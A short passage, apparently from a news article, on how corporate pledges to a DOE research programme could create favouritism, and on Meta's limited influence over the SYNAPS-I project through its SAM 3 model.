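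Gil thinks the programme was always meant to include the private sector, along with universities and charitable foundations. DOE has some protection against favouritism because expert reviewers assessed the competing proposals and universities lead most of the winning teams. The rule against dependence on one supplier's systems should also help. But none of these safeguards covers the pledges. A company can decide what to offer and on what terms, and laboratories short of money may find it hard to refuse.

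Meta's influence on SYNAPS-I is probably weaker than a major supplier's would be, because the team can replace the models without asking Meta. Meta's design choices still shaped the project to some extent. For example, Meta trained SAM 3 without 3D scans, and the laboratories have had to work around that.
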